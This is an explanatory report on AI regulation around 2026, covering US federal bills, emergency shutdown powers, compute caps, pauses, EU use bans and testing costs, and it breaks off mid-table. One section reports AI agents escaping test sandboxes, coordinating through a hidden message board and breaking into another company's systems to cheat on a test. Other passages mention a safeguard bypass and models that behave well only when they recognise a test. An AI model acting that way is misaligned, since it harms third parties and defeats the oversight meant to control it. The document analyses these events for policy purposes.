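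Anthropic has been circulating its own draft federal bill, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim argues that the bill could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now, and that passing it might prevent stronger laws later. The criticism is notable because Anthropic supported SB 53 and was one of the sources of the Illinois audit requirement.

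On 19 November, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act. In her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, she promised that the full bill text would follow. Small changes in that text could matter a lot, particularly changes to the benefit standard or to when preemption starts.

On the same day, three other House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline of a competing bill, the SAFE AI Act. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more transparent. It would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Maloy says it would also bring in outsiders to check companies' work.

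The proposal differs most clearly from the FRONTIER Act on preemption. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could adopt stricter rules, and Maloy wants Utah and other states to be able to set their own safeguards. Developers could therefore face federal duties on top of existing state ones. Complying with both would cost more than complying with a single national law, but a weak federal rule would do less damage because states could add to it. The sponsors are still asking for comments before they write the full text.

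Senators have been discussing a federal power to block model releases. The burden on developers would depend mostly on how often the government used it. If every frontier model needed permission, the American system would resemble China's, though it would probably target different harms, and all developers would have to wait for the regulator. If officials could step in only after finding a specific danger, most releases would go ahead without delay, but the government would need to learn about the danger in time. OpenAI's proposed compulsory evaluation could provide that warning, but its main appeal to developers was that it could not block a release, and combining it with a blocking power would remove that appeal.

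None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 expires, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. Until Congress acts, federal testing before release remains voluntary, and developers' binding duties come from the states and abroad.

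## Limits on training and on running models internally

Most testing rules take effect when a company releases a model, but a model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test, and the incident has become a leading argument for development limits.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several of the company's models could break into software. OpenAI ran the models in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, with fewer safeguards than its commercial products have. The models got out of the sandboxes, shared discoveries through an improvised message board, reached the internet and searched other companies' computers for answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports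 unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site.

Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI blames overly hard tasks and training that had rewarded some kinds of cheating. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board. Some agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) judged the attack unethical and refused to take part, but others continued.

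Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings, and failed to act on them, before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents began leaving each other messages during training on 12 May, and one agent reached the internet two weeks later. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand what it meant, and testing resumed. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July, and OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July.

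A test at the point of release would have come too late. A duty to test before release would also not have applied to the model behind most of the attack, because it was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Even if testers had examined the product as sold, they might have found little wrong, since OpenAI later found that its ordinary ChatGPT set-up could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

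Earlier testing is not enough either, since this harm happened during a test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that release is no longer the important threshold, because a capable model with bad aims will cause harm during training or internal tests. Someone has to watch the model at that stage and be able to stop it.

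OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but the company had not applied its monitors to these tests. It now requires such monitoring for its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI adopted this small development limit voluntarily and can drop it.

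### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. It would apply to every frontier developer, including laboratories that release nothing and would otherwise have few duties under the bill. The Secretary would first have to find that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the U.S. House text defines as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending.

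The summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes provisional and final orders. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, after which it can continue only if the Secretary makes a new finding. The developer can request a fast hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court.

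A violation could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful one would be a crime. The large developer in the first section's example, with $1 million of income at stake each day, would lose $45 million by obeying a 45-day ban on sales, but defying it could cost up to $450 million.

An order would also apply to the developer's affiliates and to modified versions of the model, so a company couldn't avoid it by fine-tuning the model or moving it to a subsidiary.

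The power would have been hard to use in response to the July incident. The breach fell far short of the bill's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so the Secretary would have had to find that worse harm was imminent. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but a court might not consider that imminent.

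Timing would also have been a problem. OpenAI did not link its models to the breach until 20 July. Even if it had reported within the bill's 72-hour deadline, the government would have learned of the attack about 12 days after the agents got in.

In a second essay, Amodei proposes a broader power to block releases, training and internal use that pose an "unacceptable risk to the public". Officials could then act earlier but would have to make harder judgements. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) supports the power and doubts that anyone can avoid contested decisions, given how poorly researchers can measure these risks.

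The US government has already used export controls, which were meant for other purposes, to restrict AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed them on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users until the department lifted the controls later that month.

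Section 8 would be more precise, since an order could cover particular users or uses and would have to state the conditions for lifting it. But a narrow order could still shut a model down completely if the company could not tell the affected users from the rest.

### The kill switch bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a separate bill on 23 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off particular users and shut the whole system down. After certain incidents, the Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The maximum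 penalties would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

Some of the triggers are lower than the FRONTIER Act's. They include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage, and a model that interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down. But the incident must already have happened, whereas Section 8 would let officials act on an impending risk.

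The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out that the Hugging Face breach might therefore not qualify. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs.

OpenAI would have a second defence. The bill covers a company only if it offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. An internal research model earns nothing. If "technology" means each model, even a very popular new model could fall outside the law for its first months on sale. The department would have to update these definitions within 90 days and could change them to cover these models.

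The breach probably didn't shape these clauses, because the bill's printed text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends. He joins the House Democratic leadership in January, so the bill could well return if it fails.

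### Caps on computing power and bans on superintelligence

An emergency order deals with one dangerous model, whereas a cap on training compute would bar all training runs above a certain size, whether or not a test had found a problem. Inspectors could estimate a run's size by multiplying the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would together perform 4 × 10^19 per second. They would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days, and a cap of 10^25 in under three days.

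A training cap would have to count later training as well as the first stage, as the FRONTIER Act's threshold does. Otherwise, a developer could stop the first stage just below the cap and do the rest as reinforcement learning. The cap would also have to fall over time as algorithms improved. A cap set above the size of today's models wouldn't have prevented the July incident, because OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already sells.

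Governments could check compliance through chip sales records, electricity use and inspections of data centres, which are too large to hide easily. They could also place people inside the companies. Amodei wants outside evaluators, such as METR, to have the same kind of access as employees, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic has committed to accepting such evaluators. The evaluators could see what a company trains, but a foreign government might not trust people whom an American company had let in.

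The chips in the example could reach the lower cap in three days and would then be free for the rest of the year. Their owner could recover much of their value by using them to serve customers with existing models. But reinforcement learning also consists largely of a model producing answers, so it can look like ordinary service from outside, and inspectors would need to check the software as well as electricity use. Switching the chips off would be easier to verify but would leave a very expensive asset idle. In either case, a company or country that abandoned the agreement could finish a 10^26 run within a month, so inspectors would have to notice within days or weeks. Destroying the chips would remove that danger but would cost the most.

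Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a cap would leave companies free to sell existing models and would limit the many small experiments that a cap on single training runs would miss. But inspectors would have to distinguish research from sales, and a company could disguise an experiment as work for a customer.

Some campaigners want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, until developers can prove it is safe. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a ban would need a substitute for testing, such as a compute cap or a list of forbidden research. It would also have to define adequate proof of safety, or it could become permanent by default.

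Lifland's standard is "high confidence" in knowing how to build such systems safely. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause until safety and security are much better, and that Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months.

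### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects.

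Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep improving methods while the large training run is delayed.

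Both assessments can be right, because a six-week delay may lose Anthropic customers if a rival launches first but barely change when someone builds a dangerous model. The estimate also covers only time. If the extra weeks prevent theft of the weights, or the 100 employees find a serious flaw in the training, the delay will have been worth much more than three days.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effects of a waiting period using the same AI Futures Project model, so the two sets of figures are not independent.

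| Wait after each new model | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

Lifland stresses that his figures are very uncertain, and he assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. A recurring wait slows progress more than a single postponement because it delays each generation of models. But researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short and thinks the companies should stop altogether.

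### What a slowdown could gain and lose

The best argument for limits is that safety researchers need time with models like today's. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models show many of the problems that matter, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. Limits can also prevent harms that testers would miss, such as those from a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

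While these limits are in force, people go without the benefits of better models. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and says his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, many people would die because of a one-year delay.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy as much value as AI would otherwise provide in 100 years. A one-year delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Someone who thinks the year would cut the risk from 10% to 5% should support the delay, and someone who thinks it would not change the risk should oppose it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether researchers would use the time well.

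The other difficulty is that if one company stops, its rivals can take its customers and build the dangerous model anyway. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's call in September to slow down, while the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had already disagreed. OpenAI has put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Companies can still change their minds, so Amodei wants governments to set common limits.

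A US law could bind every American company but not a Chinese one. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei as saying that the United States has enough of a lead over China to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to slow China down.

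Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but he wants to gain an extra year or two. A slowdown that long would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down as well. A 60-day waiting period fits within the lead, but Gould and Bostock estimate it would gain only about four months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that an international agreement is therefore probably necessary.

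### Whether weak rules lead to a ban

People who want a ban on superintelligence have to decide whether to support much weaker laws first. Incident reports and whistleblower protection could expose frightening behaviour and make politicians more willing to act. A weak law can also create the inspectors and records that a ban would need. But campaigning for weaker laws takes time away from campaigning for the ban, and after passing one, politicians may decide that they have already dealt with the problem.

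Psychologists have studied a similar question, whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. Beaman and colleagues reviewed these experiments in 1983 and found mixed results. Experiments on individuals are also weak evidence about legislatures.

The July incident is a more direct test of a weak law, and the one in force did poorly. California's SB 53 already required incident reports, but the state said this incident fell below the threshold. The public learned of the breach because Hugging Face detected it and both companies disclosed it. The FRONTIER Act defines an incident more broadly and would probably have required a report, so a weak law can produce warnings if legislators set the threshold low enough.

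There is some evidence that AI laws get stronger over time, although no weak AI law has yet led to a ban. Illinois added audits to California's model, and California's AB 1 would tighten SB 53. But AI also advanced quickly over the same period, and legislators might have proposed these changes without the earlier laws.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption of state rules gives some support to the fear that weak laws crowd out strong ones. But the July text doesn't clearly stop states from capping training, and a later Congress could pass a ban regardless of the Act. Trahan's November outline would also keep state laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast.

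An advocacy group can support a modest bill without giving up much when the bill isn't competing with a stronger one. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* lists ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute among the kill switch bill's supporters, and both also campaign against building superintelligence. Writing a statement of support takes them an afternoon, but lobbying for the bill for a year would take staff away from that campaign.

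What a weak law requires probably matters more than how strong it is. A government that wanted to enforce a compute cap would get much more help from a register of large data centres, trained inspectors and shutdown controls that companies had already tested than from a collection of published safety plans.

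## Restrictions on what models may be used for and by whom

A use restriction limits how people may use a model but, unlike a cap on training compute, does not restrict its training. Some restrictions ban a purpose for everyone, while others let only approved people use a model's powerful capabilities, such as finding flaws in software.

### Purposes the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act requires testing and also bans ten practices. The first eight bans, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full, have applied since 2 February 2025. The 2026 amendment added two more, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The bans have no compute or revenue threshold, so they cover a two-person company as well as Google.

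Most of the bans apply both to providers and to "deployers", the organisations that use a system in their work. Except for the one on police face recognition, the bans themselves don't set out how authorities should find a breach, so the last column below lists the most likely evidence.

| Banned practice | Harm | Who must comply | Likely evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people into seriously harmful decisions | Loss of money, health or free choice | Providers and deployers | Complaints, design records |
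| Exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to the same end | The same, for vulnerable people | Providers and deployers | Complaints from families or charities |
| Scoring people's behaviour or personality, then treating them unfairly because of the score | Exclusion from services | Providers and deployers | People who ask why they were refused |
| Predicting crimes from a person's profile alone | Suspicion without evidence | Providers and deployers | Police and court records |
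| Scraping faces indiscriminately for recognition databases | Loss of privacy | Providers and deployers | People who find their own photos |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Intrusive monitoring | Providers and deployers | Advertising, complaints from staff |
| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Discrimination | Providers and deployers | Advertising, technical documents |
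| Live face recognition in public places for law enforcement | Mass surveillance | Police | Authorisation records |
| Making realistic intimate images without consent | Sexual abuse | Providers and deployers, under separate tests | The images, trials of the app |
| Making child sexual abuse material | Abuse of children | Providers and deployers, under separate tests | The images, trials of the app |

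Several of these bans are narrower than they look. To prove manipulation, an authority must show that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, changed the decision, and caused or was likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that tricks a confused customer out of their savings would probably meet this test, but an advert that persuades someone to buy a more expensive phone is unlikely to. Employers may still use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, which could cover a system that detects tired lorry drivers.

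Police can use live face recognition for three purposes: finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious crimes. They need permission from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if they are refused they must stop and delete the data. They must also notify two regulators of each use. These steps take up police and court time, but they leave records that an inspector can check.

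### The ban on "nudification" apps

The two newest bans are aimed mainly at apps that turn an ordinary photo of someone into a realistic nude. Under the European Union's amending regulation, a provider breaks the law if it sells a system intended for this purpose, or if people can easily and repeatedly produce such images with its ordinary image generator and it has no reasonable safeguards against this. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system in order to make the banned material, so an accidental image doesn't count.

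Suppose a company sells a general image generator to advertising agencies. It never meant the tool to make nudes, but users discover a prompt that produces them. The company now needs state-of-the-art safeguards, such as cleaner training data, trained refusals, output filters and a way to report abuse. It must also correct the misuse it hears about. To know whether its safeguards work, it has to try to get past them, so this use ban also creates a duty to test. Under the regulation, the ban on child sexual abuse material should not prevent legitimate testing of a system's compliance, where national law permits it.

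The regulation exempts cartoons, medical simulations and images made with the person's explicit consent, and it doesn't stop developers from building the underlying technical capability.

The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If a teenager made a fake nude of a classmate, the authorities would have to use criminal law against the teenager and the Act against the company that supplied the app.

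During the negotiations, member states disagreed about adding new bans to a law that companies were already preparing for. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Finland objected that this would reduce predictability, while Ireland supported the bans. Companies had a little over four months between the publication of the final text and the start of the bans.

### Finding and punishing breaches

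The EU's first eight bans began in February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them applied only from 2 August 2026, 18 months later, according to a report published by the Council of the EU. Many governments were also late in naming their national contact points. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that in March 2026 the official list had entries for only eight of the 27 member states.

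National authorities and the AI Office now share enforcement. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, people can complain to them or go directly to court, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) adds that the lower of the two limits applies to smaller businesses. A start-up with a turnover of €1 million could therefore face a fine of up to €70,000. National authorities can make a company correct or withdraw a system, generally within 15 working days.

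These penalties work best against companies that regulators can locate and that have a reputation to protect. On the day after the nudification ban began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge the law, but an anonymous website abroad may never pay a fine. The Commission has therefore also pressed the companies that lead people to these apps. Under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the apps from spreading.

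### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois banned therapy by AI through the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The law is meant to protect people in distress from harmful chatbot advice. Nobody may offer therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists can still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, but they may not let it treat clients directly or make treatment decisions on its own. The state's professional licensing department can investigate and impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

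If a company advertises its app as an AI therapist, the advertising is evidence against the company. The law is much harder to apply to a general chatbot that people confide in, because its developer doesn't claim to offer therapy, even though the conversations may be nearly identical. Some companies could respond by calling their product a "wellness companion" and changing little else.

The ban costs AI developers very little, but it could be a greater burden on patients. People who can't afford a therapist lose a cheap substitute, which hurts them if the substitute would have helped and benefits them if it would have made them worse. A state could allow supervised trials to find out which is the case before deciding whether to keep the ban.

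### Limiting powerful skills to approved users

Banning a purpose is less useful when good and bad users ask for the same thing. Defenders and attackers both ask about software flaws, for example. The same problem arises in biology, where a vaccine researcher may ask how a virus escapes the immune system. In both fields, a developer can give a less restricted model only to people it has approved.

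The federal executive order of June 2026 assumes this kind of staged release, in which "trusted partners" get a model before the public does. Anthropic has gone further. In his second essay on pacing AI development, Amodei said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. No law requires the pause, and Anthropic can decide for itself when the filters are good enough.

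Approving users takes staff and time. A developer has to confirm each applicant's identity, employer and purpose, then watch for stolen passwords and for approved users who misuse the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 honest security workers and 100 attackers apply, and each check costs $50, for a total of $505,000. If the developer approves 90% of the honest workers and 5% of the attackers, it keeps out 95 attackers but also 1,000 honest workers. Those workers are likely to be volunteers who maintain free software, researchers in poorer countries and staff at small organisations, because they have the least paperwork to prove what they do. Some of them look after software that millions of people use.

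A developer that can't reliably check who its users are may have to exclude everyone, as Anthropic did when the June 2026 export controls barred foreign nationals from two of its models.

Everyone else gets the version with filters, which sometimes refuse harmless requests. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that filters aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points across a sample of its ordinary traffic, or 38 extra refusals per 10,000 requests. The filters also increased the computing power needed to run the model by about 24%. Both figures are nearly two years old, and filters have changed since.

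An average like this can hide a large burden on a few people. If biologists sent 1% of the requests and received all the extra refusals, the filters would block 38% of their requests. Filters against cyberattacks may be worse in this respect, since writing and repairing software is one of the main uses people pay for. China's 5% limit on wrongful refusals isn't comparable, because it applies to deliberately sensitive questions rather than ordinary traffic.

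Restricted release also reduces sales. The large developer in the first section has $1 million of income at stake each day. If approved customers would provide a fifth of that income, a 60-day pause on general release would cost the developer $48 million. The actual loss would be smaller if customers kept paying for the developer's older models, and larger if they moved to a rival permanently.

In return, defenders get time to use the new model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. This advantage lasts only until another developer releases a similar model to everyone, which could take months or weeks. It also helps little if defenders find flaws faster than anyone can fix them. Restricting access to biological skills may be useful for longer, because nothing protects people from a new virus as quickly as a software update fixes a flaw.

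### Whether to regulate models or uses

Use restrictions and testing rules burden different companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the usual argument for each. Supporters of use restrictions want developers to be free to experiment without having to get licences or meet technical standards. Supporters of rules on models, such as testing requirements, want a few developers to do the compliance work so that everyone else can use AI as they like.

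Ball and Ramakrishnan think use rules can easily be the more expensive kind, because they cover far more people. Their example is House Bill 1709, which Texas considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected someone's access to jobs, loans, healthcare and other services. The bill defined a "decision" so broadly that it could have included small steps towards the final one. A company might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advert, or to use a chatbot to help write the job description.

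They illustrate this with a small business, although they say the bill exempted small businesses. The example still works for a medium-sized company, which might decide that a chatbot isn't worth the paperwork, or let only senior managers approve new uses. Developers would then lose customers even though the law's main burden fell on someone else.

Use restrictions also come too late for some dangers. If a model learns during training to deceive people, the bank or law firm that buys it has little chance of noticing. Lawmakers would also have to predict which uses of AI will be important, even though its uses keep changing.

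But Ball and Ramakrishnan don't favour rules on models either. Training compute is a poor guide to danger, and they show that it is also hard to count. A developer might generate training data with another model, or restart a failed training run halfway through, and a law would have to specify whether that computation counts. Two states could set different rules for this and so disagree about whether the same model is covered. A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would avoid the counting problem, but it would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities.

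They would instead regulate the companies that build the most advanced AI. Their sample law would apply to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. It could cover risks that aren't tied to a single model, such as a stolen training method or an employee who sabotages safety work. A company could report on all its systems at regular intervals, so nobody would need to decide whether a small update counts as a new model. American regulators already regulate many banks and insurers this way.

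The FRONTIER Act moves in this direction by adding revenue and spending tests to its compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this sort of mixture a sensible intermediate step.

They admit that their proposed law, which covers only the biggest spenders, will miss most of the danger if models well behind the frontier become able to help someone make a biological weapon. They have no very good answer, but suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They also accept that some rules on use will still be necessary.

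The EU's nudification ban suggests that lawmakers do not have to choose strictly between regulating uses and regulating providers. It bans a use but puts much of the work of preventing it on providers, who can block thousands of abusive requests with one filter. This division makes sense when the provider can foresee the misuse and limit it. It would make less sense for unfair hiring, where the employer knows how it uses the tool and the model's developer may not.

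### How a weak safety rule can backfire

A use rule can also change how much safety work the developer does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do. In their game, a developer builds a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it for a field such as healthcare. A regulator sets the rules before either company acts.

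The game has three steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The developer decides how much performance and safety to build into its model, or stays out of the market.
3. The specialist sees the result and decides how much of each to add, or stays out. It then sells the product, and the two companies share the revenue.

In the paper's simplest example, revenue equals the product's final performance plus its final safety, and each company gets half. Each pays a cost equal to the square of what it adds, so every further improvement costs more than the last:

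Company's payoff = ½ × (final performance + final safety) − (performance it adds)² − (safety it adds)²

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 of safety, and the product ends up at 0.5. If the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4, which is less than it already reaches, the developer knows that the specialist will have to bring the product up to 0.4 alone if the developer adds no safety. By adding none, the developer gives up 0.05 in revenue, because its half share of the safety revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.2. It also saves 0.0625 in costs, so it is better off doing nothing. The specialist then adds only the required 0.4, and the final product is less safe than it was without the rule.

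Putting suitable minimums on both companies has the opposite effect. The table applies the formula to three cases:

| Rule | Safety the developer adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| Developer must reach 0.3 and specialist 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.398 | 0.398 |

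In the last case the product is safer and both companies earn more. Without the rule, they could still promise each other to do the extra work, but the specialist acts last and would do better by breaking its promise. The developer knows this, so it wouldn't keep its promise either. The rule lets each company rely on the other to do the extra work.

The rule on the specialist backfires only if it is weak. In this example, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, one between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, and one somewhat above 0.5 makes it safer. If the minimum is far too high, the specialist may drop out. A rule on the developer alone never backfires in the model. Laufer and colleagues also let the companies renegotiate their shares of the revenue after learning what the rule is, and some weak rules still backfired.

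The paper proves that some weak rule on the specialist will backfire whenever costs follow this general squared form and both companies would invest in performance and safety without regulation. The proof does not show how common such rules are or how much they would reduce safety in real markets. The paper does not test any of this on real companies.

The model also simplifies a great deal. It treats safety as one number that everyone can measure, and it assumes that the regulator catches and punishes every breach. It also assumes that customers pay more for safer products, because otherwise neither company would add any safety and a rule couldn't reduce it. The specialist can't make the AI system less safe, although fine-tuning sometimes does. The proofs cover one developer and one specialist with no competitors, but a real developer that cut its safety work might lose its customers to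 a rival.

The AI Act's rules for hiring tools partly resemble the case that backfires. The toolmaker must meet standards for accuracy and bias, while the developer of an ordinary general-purpose model doesn't have to test it for bias. If the standards are lower than what toolmakers already achieve, developers could have a reason to leave more of the work on accuracy and bias to toolmakers. The effect may be small, because a developer with customers in hundreds of fields is unlikely to redesign its model around the rules for one. Regulators could reduce the risk by measuring how well existing tools perform before setting the standards.

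## What testing costs a large developer

Unlike the companies in the game that Laufer and colleagues studied, real developers don't know exactly what their safety work costs, and outsiders' estimates of the cost of a testing law vary widely. For the largest developers, the tests themselves cost little. Testing can also slow a company down, but nobody has measured well by how much.

### A thousandth of a training run

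The blogger Scott Alexander (2025) argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that testing is cheap. He is referring to laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which he calls "relatively cheap asks".

Alexander started with METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that already test AI models, and guessed that their budgets were $5 million and $15 million a year. He rounded the total up to $25 million because a large company pays higher salaries. He expected OpenAI to spend $25 billion to $75 billion on training GPT-6, which had not come out yet. If training cost $25 billion, testing would add 0.1%.

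He then asked people who work at AI companies whether this seemed right. They said most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. Alexander allowed perhaps another 1% for later rules, such as outside audits and chips that reveal their location. He estimated that America has about ten times as much computing power as China, and calculated that these rules would reduce the ratio to about 9.8 to one.

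*The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024), by Claudia Wilson of the Center for AI Policy, estimated that a good set of pre-deployment tests would cost about $235,000. That was 0.12% of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini and 0.3% of the $78 million for GPT-4. Wilson expected the share to fall as training became more expensive.

Alexander's testing budget is about a hundred times Wilson's, yet both arrive at roughly 0.1%. The match is mostly a coincidence. Wilson priced one set of tests for one model, while Alexander priced a year's work by two organisations and compared it with a far more expensive training run.

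### What to compare the tests with

Alexander's $25 billion looks much too high for one training run. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI programmes, puts the cost of training a 2026 frontier model in the hundreds of millions of dollars, with projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for late 2027. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs for the models it released, and the rest paid for experiments, training data and other research.

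Companies have grown a lot since then. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. The table compares these amounts with Alexander's $25 million and the tenfold increase his contacts suggested.

| Compared with | Amount | $25 million as a share | $250 million as a share |
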